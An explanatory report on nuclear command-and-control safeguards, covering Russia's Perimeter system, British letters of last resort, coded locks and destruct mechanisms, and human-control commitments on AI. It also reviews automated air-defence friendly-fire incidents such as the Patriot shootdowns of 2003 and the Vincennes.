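The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, and in 2018 Viktor Yesin, the forces' former chief of staff, said that it worked and had been improved. He added that by the time it operated, Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. Those might be enough, since one Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

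Much less is known about how ready it is. Nicholas Thompson told ABC News in 2009 (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*) that it was in place but on lower alert than during the Cold War. The warning equipment around it had decayed by then. Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* reports that after the Soviet collapse several radars stood outside Russian territory and most of the satellites were at or near the end of their working lives. Russia later spent heavily on replacing them. The Moscow Times (2020) quotes Vladimir Putin telling officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today".

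Russia's published doctrine has moved towards earlier nuclear use. The 2020 version allows it after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. The doctrine therefore permits launch on warning, which would make Perimeter less important. Podvig suspects the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and thinks the basic procedure has probably changed little since Soviet times.

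In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. The exchange shows that Russian politicians now find Perimeter useful as a public threat, but it revealed nothing about how the system works.

### Rockets without sensors, and letters in a safe

The United States built a similar set of rockets without a comparable trigger. From the 1960s until 1991 the Air Force kept the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which eventually used Minuteman missiles. A crew would record an authenticated launch message and fire the missile, which would broadcast it to bombers, submarines and other missile crews. The people who received the message still had to authenticate the order and carry it out. Today the United States relies mainly on aircraft for this purpose,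 which can relay orders to submarines and launch land-based missiles by radio.

The American rockets solved the problem of broken communication links but left open who would give the order if the president was dead. According to Blair, the United States dealt with this through pre-delegation, giving commanders launch authority in advance. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior officers could order retaliation if they had lost contact with the national leadership and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Blair points out that similar conditions would trigger the Soviet system, which relied more on technology and gave fewer people launch authority. A general who doubts the evidence can at least telephone somebody or wait.

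Britain relies on letters that each new prime minister writes by hand to the commander of each of its four missile submarines. The crew locks the letter in a safe on board, and the commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The options are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

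No intruder can alter a handwritten letter over a network. The weak point is that an enemy might jam broadcasts and naval signals to make the commander believe the government is gone. But a submarine commander can listen on many channels for hours or days, and jamming all of them for that long would be far harder than cutting one cable.

The letters would also let Kavka's reluctant leader bluff. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be wrong can order the commander not to fire, and this doesn't weaken deterrence because nobody else knows what the letter says. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. But the instruction may be years old, and the prime minister who wrote it could not have known who would attack or why.

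| Arrangement | Trigger | Human decision that remains | Default when contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter with a timer (rejected) | No stop order within a set period | Activation and cancellation | Launch |
| Perimeter with a sensor trigger (disputed) | Signs of nuclear explosions and a dead or silent leadership | Activation | Launch, if the sensors report explosions |
| Perimeter as Podvig describes it | Explosions, lost contact and prior authorisation | Activation, then an assessment at a reserve command post | The reserve post may decide |
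| Emergency Rocket Communications System | An order from a commander | The order, the rocket launch and the response of each crew | No launch without an order |
| American pre-delegation | Lost contact and signs of explosions | A senior commander's judgement | The commander may decide |
| British letters | The commander concludes that the government is gone | The prime minister's instruction and the commander's judgement | Whatever the letter says |

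Perimeter with a timer is the most dangerous of these systems if somebody tampers with communications, because lost contact alone is enough to cause a launch. In all the others, lost contact either has no effect by itself or only allows a person or a second test to decide whether to launch.

### What governments promise

Since 2022 several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

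| Commitment | Wording | Legal force | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy, which a later administration can replace | Congress, in part |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever use Britain makes of AI | Policy | Parliament, in part |
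| Joint paper by France, Britain and the US, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" in actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Political promise to other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | No inspection |
| Biden–Xi understanding, November 2024 | "The need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement by two leaders | No inspection |
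| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Statement of policy in a law, without a ban | Congress |
| Russian nuclear doctrine, 2024 | The president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons | Presidential decree | No outside check |

These promises differ in what they would forbid. Suppose a leader switched on a fully automatic Perimeter during a crisis and then died. The joint paper would rule this out, because it requires human involvement in carrying out the decision as well as in making it. The Biden–Xi wording is less clear, since a government could argue that the leader had exercised human control by switching the system on. Russia's doctrine is ambiguous in the same way, and Russia is a party to neither the joint paper nor the Biden–Xi understanding.

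The American law, Section 1638, comes closest to dealing with a compromised machine. It applies its principle to the "validation of communications from command authorities", which covers the danger of a forged order, and to the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. A stronger American bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023, would have barred federal spending on systems that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in the Congress in which it was introduced.

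The American armed forces are giving AI more of the work that leads up to a decision. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, in reference to analyzing large streams of data. Kimball fears that the speed of such systems may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. This use of AI is compatible with a promise about who decides, but whether it keeps a human in the loop for everything critical to "informing" the president depends on how closely people check the software's output.

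Another government would find any of these promises very hard to verify. Satellites can count silos, and in 1984 American intelligence could track a command missile in flight, but neither method can show whether a person or a program ordered the launch. Inspectors would need access to the software and to the procedures in the bunker, and no nuclear power is likely to grant that to an enemy who might use it to break into the system. Even with access, inspectors would learn only how the system was set on the day they visited, and its operators might be able to make it automatic later by changing one setting.

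Neither the people nor the machines in these systems have been tested in a real nuclear attack. The 1984 exercise took place in peacetime, with the General Staff alive and its communication links working. No Perimeter crew has had to decide whether lost contact meant that Moscow had been destroyed, and no British submarine commander has had to open the prime minister's letter of last resort.

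## Devices that disable or destroy weapons, keys and computers

Some devices stop a weapon from working even if somebody nearby wants to use it. Most are meant to guard against thieves, accidents or disobedient crews, and they differ in how much they damage the equipment they disable.

| Device | What triggers it | What it leaves behind | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber turn-back | No attack order arrives by a set point | A bomber flying home with its weapons | Committing too early to an attack |
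| Coded lock | Nobody has entered the right code | An intact weapon that cannot be armed | Theft and unauthorised use |
| Limit on wrong codes | Too many wrong entries | A weapon that needs resetting or rebuilding | Guessing the code |
| Commanded disabling | An authorised person sends a code | A warhead with ruined parts | Imminent capture |
| Tamper protection | Sensors detect an attempt to open or bypass the weapon | A warhead with ruined parts | A skilled thief |
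| Weak link | Fire or other abnormal conditions | A dead firing circuit | Accidents |
| Destruction after launch | A coded radio signal | Debris, or a missile diverted from its target | A launch that should not have happened |
| Key erasure | A button, an opened case or an alarm | Working equipment without its keys | Capture of codes |

### Turning back and staying locked

The term "fail-safe" entered nuclear planning with bombers. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a policy brief for the European Leadership Network (ELN), quotes a 1958 memorandum by the US Air Force chief of staff that describes a way to launch the bombers on alert while ensuring they would not continue to their targets "unless specifically instructed to do so". Commanders could get the aircraft off vulnerable runways before they knew whether a warning was real. If an enemy jammed the radio, the bombers would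 go home, so the main danger was a forged order to continue. The procedure depends on a long flight and a crew that can turn round, so it cannot be used with ballistic missiles, which have short flights and no crew.

Coded locks, or permissive action links, came from a worry about allies' control of American nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a security textbook (Anderson, 2020), quotes an account of American inspectors at a German airfield who found an aircraft loaded with usable nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one 18-year-old American sentry on guard. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, but one inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead. President Kennedy later ordered technical controls on the roughly 7,000 American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

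The first locks were simple, and a thief might have wired around some of them. Designers later buried the lock deep inside the weapon and lengthened the codes from four digits to six and then twelve. They wanted the weapon to be useless without the code, even to a thief who had its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. Installation was slow. Twenty years after development began, about half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks. Anderson also reports Bruce Blair's claim that Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, kept the codes for Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. Others say a launch also required other codes.

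A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so somebody who tried one every five seconds would find it within 14 hours. Later locks therefore limit the number of attempts. Ten guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. On the most advanced locks, too many wrong codes make the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it, so anyone who can reach the keypad can disable the weapon by repeatedly entering wrong codes. This is good if a thief does it, but it would be a serious weakness if an enemy could enter codes from a distance.

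Locks also take time to open. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a STRATCOM testing instruction that requires the armed services to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and complete every step, including unlocking the weapons, within the time limit. But STRATCOM leaves this estimate out of its figure for weapon reliability, so the published method gives no overall probability that an order would lead to a detonation.

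Another problem is who should hold the code if the president may be dead. One solution is secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. In Anderson's illustration, the code is a point on an axis, and somebody draws a random line through it. Each cabinet minister receives a different point on the line. One point is not enough to determine the line, but two ministers can combine their points to draw it and find the code where it crosses the axis.

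The number of shares required determines the balance between positive and negative control. Suppose three officials each hold one share, and each official has a 10 per cent chance of having it stolen and a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach when needed.

| Shares needed to unlock | Chance that an enemy has enough | Chance that the owners do not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
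| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

These illustrative figures assume that thefts and deaths are independent, but one bomb on a capital could kill all three officials, and one intruder in the computer that created the shares could copy every share.

### Ruining the warhead

Some weapons can also destroy their own vital parts. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes command disablement, which ruins critical components when somebody activates it, and active protection, which can detect tampering and ruin them automatically. According to Anderson, the methods include explosive charges that wreck components or scatter the plutonium without a nuclear explosion. This may contaminate the site, but it leaves a thief without a usable bomb.

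Disabling a weapon by command requires someone who can still reach it or send it a signal. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the Jupiter missiles there if they would otherwise be launched without Kennedy's permission. That instruction relied on the commander acting faster than the people with the missiles. Automatic protection doesn't depend on anyone acting first, and it has to work on every weapon separately. Anderson explains that designers assume a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its own technicians, to get one that worked.

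Accidents need a different kind of protection, because a fire could set off a weapon without anyone entering a code. In modern American warheads, a barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from stray electricity. Current can reach those parts only through two switches called strong links. One closes after a specific signal from the operator, and the other after sensors detect the right conditions, such as a missile's acceleration followed by free fall. The barrier also encloses a weak link, such as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, and the weapon cannot detonate without it. The Nuclear Weapon Archive explains that an accident severe enough to defeat the strong links should break the weak link first.

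Each strong link is supposed to let power through in fewer than one in a thousand abnormal events. If two strong links fail independently, both would fail in fewer than one in a million such events, but a single violent crash might defeat both. The weak link is partly meant for that case, and it has to fail before the strong links do.

Older weapons had less protection. When a B-52 crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, the accident defeated all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its bombs. Engineers developed the modern design to reduce such risks, but they have to estimate its failure rates from tests and analysis because they cannot crash thousands of live weapons to measure them. A 2001 history by William Stevens, a former Sandia National Laboratories official, obtained by the National Security Archive, includes a warning that the risk of unintended detonation "cannot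 be zero" and can never really be known.

### Destroying a missile after launch

When the United States tests a missile, a safety officer can destroy it by radio if it flies off course. Operational nuclear missiles reportedly have no such system. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, trace its absence to Strategic Air Command, which feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to blow up every American missile in flight. They quote its former commander, General Thomas Power, warning that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable agents "dud" the weapon.

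The physicist Sherman Frankel made a detailed case for fitting nuclear missiles with systems that could destroy them after launch. His paper, *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), starts from a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each country had to make every effort to render harmless or destroy any of its nuclear weapons involved in an accident or unauthorised launch, but Frankel pointed out that neither could do much about a missile already in flight. He searched archives and questioned former senior officials but found no official study of postlaunch destruction.

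His system would work in five steps:

1. Satellites, radars or sensors near the silo detect the launch.
2. They report it to a control centre.
3. Somebody with authority over launches decides whether to abort.
4. The centre sends a coded signal to the missile, normally through satellites.
5. The owner tells the target country where the missile is and when it will explode.

The radio link would be easy to build. Frankel calculated that a satellite in high orbit could broadcast 50 destruct codes, six times each, with no more than 12 watts of transmitting power. Most of the cost would come from launching satellites and adding receivers to the warheads.

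Convincing the target country that the warhead had been disarmed would be harder. The cheapest method would be to disarm it silently, but the country's radars would still show a warhead on the way. A conventional explosion might be a trick that left the warhead intact. Frankel therefore considered a very small nuclear explosion far above the Earth, which the target country's satellites could confirm from its X-rays. Cruise missiles could instead turn towards an empty stretch of ocean, climb to where radar could see them and transmit a signal.

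Power objected that an enemy could use the same mechanism to disarm the force. Frankel thought guessing the code would be hopeless. A random number of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 attempts would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of success. The receiver would accept signals only briefly and allow only a few attempts, and its owners could keep changing the times and frequencies.

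The code also has to travel between the missile and the control centre without anyone reading it. Frankel suggested a one-time pad, a second random number that both ends already hold and use only once. Suppose the destruct code is 011010 and the pad is 110110. The sender writes 1 where the digits match and 0 where they differ, which gives 010011. The receiver compares 010011 with the pad in the same way to recover the code. An eavesdropper who intercepts 010011 without having the pad learns nothing about the code.

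Stealing the code is a more serious threat. Frankel proposed changing codes regularly, storing them in separate groups so that one spy could expose only part of the force, and splitting individual codes between centres. Even with authentication, an intruder with the commander's and the weapon's private keys could forge an order, as the Arms Control Association's *The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control* notes.

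Frankel's final proposal was a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. The mechanism would stay active in peacetime and during a crisis. Once the president had irrevocably decided on a nuclear attack, the control centre would send the switch-off code, making any stolen destruct codes useless.

This works well against a deliberate attack if the switch-off code gets through before the enemy uses a stolen code. It suits launch on warning less well, because sending the switch-off code gives up the chance to destroy missiles launched by mistake. Frankel therefore excluded launch on warning from his rule about sending the code after a legitimate launch. On Blair's timeline, American ICBMs start leaving their silos at minute 22, and real Russian warheads would have exploded by about minute 30. The president would have to keep the destruct mechanism active for those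 eight minutes, during which an enemy with stolen codes could destroy missiles already launched. If the warheads did explode, the switch-off code would then have to travel over links that the attack might have damaged.

A recall system is attractive because it would let the president destroy missiles launched on a false warning. American ICBMs would take about half an hour to reach Russia, so if no incoming warheads exploded, the president would have at least 22 minutes to destroy the missiles. But Russia's radars would meanwhile show a large American attack, and its leaders would have to trust a telephone call saying that the missiles would soon explode in space. They might launch their own weapons first. Frankel also recognised that a leader who could recall missiles might launch them to make an opponent back down, although he thought history made this unlikely. A recall system would be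 much safer for one missile launched by mistake than for hundreds launched on a false warning.

Allen and Levin argue that better encryption has weakened the old objection. They propose a one-way link with codes set just before launch. Their argument assumes that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, which is the hardest thing for its owner to prove. A signal sent over the link also could not reach a warhead for much of its last minute, when hot gas surrounds it as it re-enters the atmosphere.

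### Erasing keys before somebody takes them

Zeroisation means overwriting secret keys so that nobody can recover them. In a nuclear command post, this would stop a captor from issuing orders that looked real, but it would also stop the rightful crew until somebody loaded new keys.

Blowing up a device may not destroy the keys inside it. Anderson describes a test in which a control device from an American airborne command post blew itself up, but chip fragments about a millimetre across survived and might have held readable keys. Programmers then changed the software to split each key into two parts and store them more than a millimetre apart. Anderson also says the "football", the case of command equipment that follows the president, is thick to protect its codes. An attacker might fire a very fast jet of hot gas through the case to disable its alarm, and the extra distance gives the alarm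 time to erase the codes.

FIPS 140-3, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2019, is a security standard for cryptographic modules in ordinary government equipment. These modules are the hardware or software that holds and uses keys. The standard has four levels of security, and even the lowest requires a way to erase unprotected secret keys. At level 3, opening a cover or door on the module must trigger immediate erasure. At level 4, the module must detect a break-in attempt from any direction and erase its keys too quickly for an intruder to interrupt. The standard applies to sensitive but unclassified information, so nuclear command equipment falls under separate, classified rules.

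Automatic erasure matters because people under pressure often do not finish destroying secret material by hand. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3E surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. Its 24 crew members had no formal training in destroying the secret material on board, so they improvised, attacking equipment with an axe and pouring coffee into computers. A joint Navy and National Security Agency assessment, which The Intercept published in 2017, found that they had left behind cryptographic keys, manuals and computers containing usable data. China held the crew for eleven days and returned the aircraft in pieces in July.

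The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and its crew had to keep a badly damaged plane in the air while they worked. A bunker crew might have better tools and more warning. But a plan that relies on people to destroy many separate items can fail even if everyone tries to follow it, and losing one important key may be enough to make it fail. Automatic erasure would have spared the crew from destroying the keys, though they would still have had to destroy the paper documents. But an enemy who could set off the alarm could then have disabled the equipment, as with any machine that disables itself on suspicion.

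### A proper order given by mistake

These devices are strongest against somebody who has a weapon but no authority to use it. They also protect against failures of ordinary procedure. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six live warheads for 36 hours after crews loaded them on an aircraft by mistake. Anderson uses the case to criticise the common practice of multiplying each person's chance of missing an error, which gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that five people all miss it if each has a one in ten chance. Unlike a coded lock, which works the same whether or not a guard is on duty, people may do less when they expect others to check, and in this case several did not check at all.

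None of these devices protects against a president who gives a valid order after a false warning. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* ties the always/never rule to the president's authorisation, so under that rule a deceived president's order is still proper and the locks should open. The order contains the unlock codes, and *Loose Cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes a system designed to "speedily enable, not block" its execution.

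Software safeguards have the same limit. The Arms Control Association reports that the Air Force requires its nuclear software to make stopping a launch much easier than starting one, and that it commissions studies of how somebody might launch without authorization. These are sensible protections against a hacker who tries to send a launch command, but one who sends false missile tracks to the warning system doesn't have to defeat them, because the president would give the genuine command.

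Some measures do help with false warnings by delaying the point of no return. The bomber procedure is one. Another, mentioned in the Pentagon's 1996 manual, is to remove critical parts from weapons and store them separately until an order arrives. Reassembly would take time, during which a false warning might become obvious. But an attacker could strike before reassembly was complete, so this measure too suits a country with a secure second-strike force.

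### Reviews that look for weaknesses

The United States has twice commissioned an outside review of these safeguards. The first, led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick from 1990 to 1992, examined both unauthorised use and the reliability of genuine orders. Much of its report is still secret. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds strong evidence that the review led to the addition of coded control devices to ballistic missile submarines, completed in 1996 or 1997. In 1990 Frankel had found retired submarine commanders "implacably opposed" to such locks. If forced to choose, they somewhat preferred destruct devices, which would not stop a captain from firing.

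The Kirkpatrick committee also studied destruct devices, for missiles and later for bombs. The published version lists five options: passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. An active-enable missile would presumably work like the 1958 bomber procedure and disarm itself unless it received a signal in flight. The public record does not show which option the committee preferred, if any, and contains little evidence that the Pentagon acted on this part of the review.

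Congress ordered the second review in the defence act for fiscal 2022 because of new threats in cyberspace, space and information warfare. NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review* says the aim was to find ways to prevent unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons, including use after a false warning. This is a wider task than improving locks. According to NTI, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. Berghofer, writing in October 2025, assumed the briefing had not yet happened. NTI is probably better informed, because it helped Congress draft the requirement. Neither source reports any published findings, so outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers recommended or whether anyone has acted on it.

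NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out its own independent fail-safe review, which a government can do without negotiating with its enemies. NTI wants reviewers from both inside and outside the government, and recommendations that cover policy and procedure as well as equipment. It has held workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. In 2026 it argued that the reviews should cover AI.

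The ELN proposals are mainly about openness. Berghofer regards France as a good model because its defence code publicly describes how the country separates the chain responsible for security from the one that carries out an order. She suggests that Britain publish more about the bodies that check its nuclear systems, and that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty exchange basic principles. The five might have to begin with a glossary, since "fail-safe" does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian. Such exchanges could show whether a rival plans for false warnings at all, which a government can disclose without revealing any codes, but they would not let one government verify another's locks or software.

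## Automatic air, missile and network defences in service

Air-defence crews and people who defend computer networks often face a smaller version of the nuclear choice. A machine reports an attack that may not be real, and they have minutes or seconds to act. Investigators have been able to study the mistakes because the countries involved survived them.

### Letting the machine fire

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how the Army came to rely on the automatic mode.

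A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, a defence against long-range nuclear missiles that the United States operated briefly in the 1970s. Once somebody gave permission to begin, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first wave of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the objects on its radar are harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, the official guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode.

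Short-range ballistic missiles changed this, because they arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the response. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that Patriots began reacting to false targets on 18 January, two days before the first real missile attack on the Dhahran area of Saudi Arabia. Soldiers in the Patriot units had no part in the decision to fire, and the units later changed to a manual mode. One wartime Army document nevertheless recorded that Patriots had intercepted a Scud missile near Dhahran on the 18th. Firing at a false target can look like a successful interception, because no missile hits the ground in either case. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war overconfident about the automatic mode.

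### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic signal asking the aircraft to identify itself and received no reply. The Patriot crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

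The British inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted identification code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was based on models used worldwide, and the inquiry thought it should have covered only the known Iraqi threat. The Army had also trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

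The inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. Even a minute gave the crew little time to reach headquarters through a relay.

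After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before each shot. This partial shutdown failed on 2 April, when radar interference created a false missile track and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only meant them to prepare. But the computer already had a target and needed no further permission, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

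US Central Command's summary, in a press report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, says instead that the battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile. In both accounts, headquarters accepted the false track. In Hawley's version, the standby arrangement was also flawed, because reconnecting the launchers amounted to an order to fire. A safer design would cancel any waiting request when the launchers are disconnected and require a new decision after they are reconnected.

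The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to request authorisation. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the restriction might have done.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board was confident that eight engagements succeeded and thought the ninth probably did. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so this was roughly one shootdown per 20,000 sorties, but it was 18 per cent of the 11 American engagements. As with nuclear warnings,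 the share of errors was high because real attacks were so rare.

The board recommended better identification equipment, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control by operators. More control helps only if operators can use it. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley to investigate, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army changed the software and later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but similar mistakes were still common in the test of the new software that Hawley described in 2007. He regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as fully automatic in practice, even with somebody at the controls.

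### When the crew misreads a correct display

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire on the aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed and recorded its civilian transponder code. But members of the crew told the captain that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed.

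The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's statements with the system's recordings. It concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data. One operator had probably picked up a military signal from another aircraft at the Iranian airfield and attributed it to the airliner. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from smaller screens, and Fogarty recommended changing this.

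In the Tornado case people believed a computer that was wrong, while on the Vincennes they misread one that was largely right. Neither a rule of always trusting the machine nor one of always trusting the crew would have prevented both errors. A better safeguard is to have a second person read the original data before hearing the crew's conclusion, though this takes time.

*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, also examines Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian missile unit shot down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran's investigators reported that the unit had misaligned its radar after moving and mistook the airliner for an incoming missile. The operator could not get a message through to the command centre and fired without permission. The procedures required him to hold fire if he lost contact, but nothing in the launcher enforced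 this.

Such mistakes continue. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one and missing the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the captain had low situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If so, having a trained pilot in control did not prevent the mistake.

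### Missile shields that nobody can test

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) gives his reasons. He argued that the software would have to recognise targets the enemy had disguised and keep working while the attack destroyed parts of its network, and that the battle would be over before programmers could correct any errors.

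Parnas's main objection was that the shield could not be properly tested. Large programs contain serious errors when first used, and engineers find many of these only under realistic conditions. Nobody can stage a nuclear attack for practice, and a simulation includes only the situations its designers have thought of. Even if the shield would have worked, its owners could not have known, so they would have had to keep their own missiles.

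The panel he left, the Eastport Study Group, reported later that year that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control. It proposed battle stations that could work largely alone, so that engineers could test one station or a small group and infer how the whole system would perform. This design would be somewhat inefficient, for example because two stations might fire at the same missile.

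Parnas replied that the stations would still need to share data and that each would be a large program nobody had tested in battle. He added that they would all face the same enemy at the same moment. Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs fail together supports him on the last point. The Eastport design would limit the damage if one station broke down or lost contact, but it offers much less protection against a mistake that all the stations share.

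Patriot showed how realistic use can reveal an error that testing has missed. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 American soldiers. According to a 1992 report by Congress's General Accounting Office, the battery's clock calculation became less accurate the longer the computer ran. After about 100 hours it was wrong by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system looked for the missile in the wrong place. Israeli users had already noticed the problem, and the Army had written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the error, but the crew did not know to do this.

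President Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield in a January 2025 executive order, and the project is now called Golden Dome. The order calls for interceptors in orbit that can hit missiles soon after launch, but it does not specify how much the software may decide on its own. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, which does not necessarily mean a person approves each shot. The Pentagon has kept most of the project's design secret, so outsiders cannot tell where a person would be involved.

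An interceptor that has to hit an ICBM while its engines are burning would usually have to launch before the warning teams report their confidence. The engines burn for about three to five minutes, and in Blair's timeline the teams do not report until four minutes after the missile's launch. Officials could authorise the system in advance during a crisis, but it might then destroy a harmless space rocket. That would be a serious error, though far less serious than firing a nuclear missile in response to the rocket.

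### When protecting a network stops it working

Software can defend a network automatically by blocking connections, shutting down computers or installing patches, which are changes that repair flaws. Any of these can interrupt the service that the software is meant to protect. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built this conflict into its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Seven computers defended copies of the same flawed programs and attacked one another's copies without human help. In each round, a program's score was proportional to

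availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program slowed down or stopped working properly. Security was 2 if no rival broke in and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 as the team broke into more of its rivals' copies. Installing a patch took the program out of service for one round.

Suppose 20 rounds remain, evaluation stays at 1 and a patch would stop every attack.

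| Choice | Total score if nobody breaks in | Total score if somebody breaks in every round without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the program alone | 40 | 20 |
| Install a patch that leaves availability at 0.95 | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| Install a patch that cuts availability to 0.5 | 19 | 19 |

The good patch is worthwhile only if the chance of constant break-ins is above about one in five. The bad patch does more harm than the intruders. These scores depend on the values DARPA chose. A hospital might value secrecy much more, and for a launch system, one break-in would do far more harm than several rounds offline.

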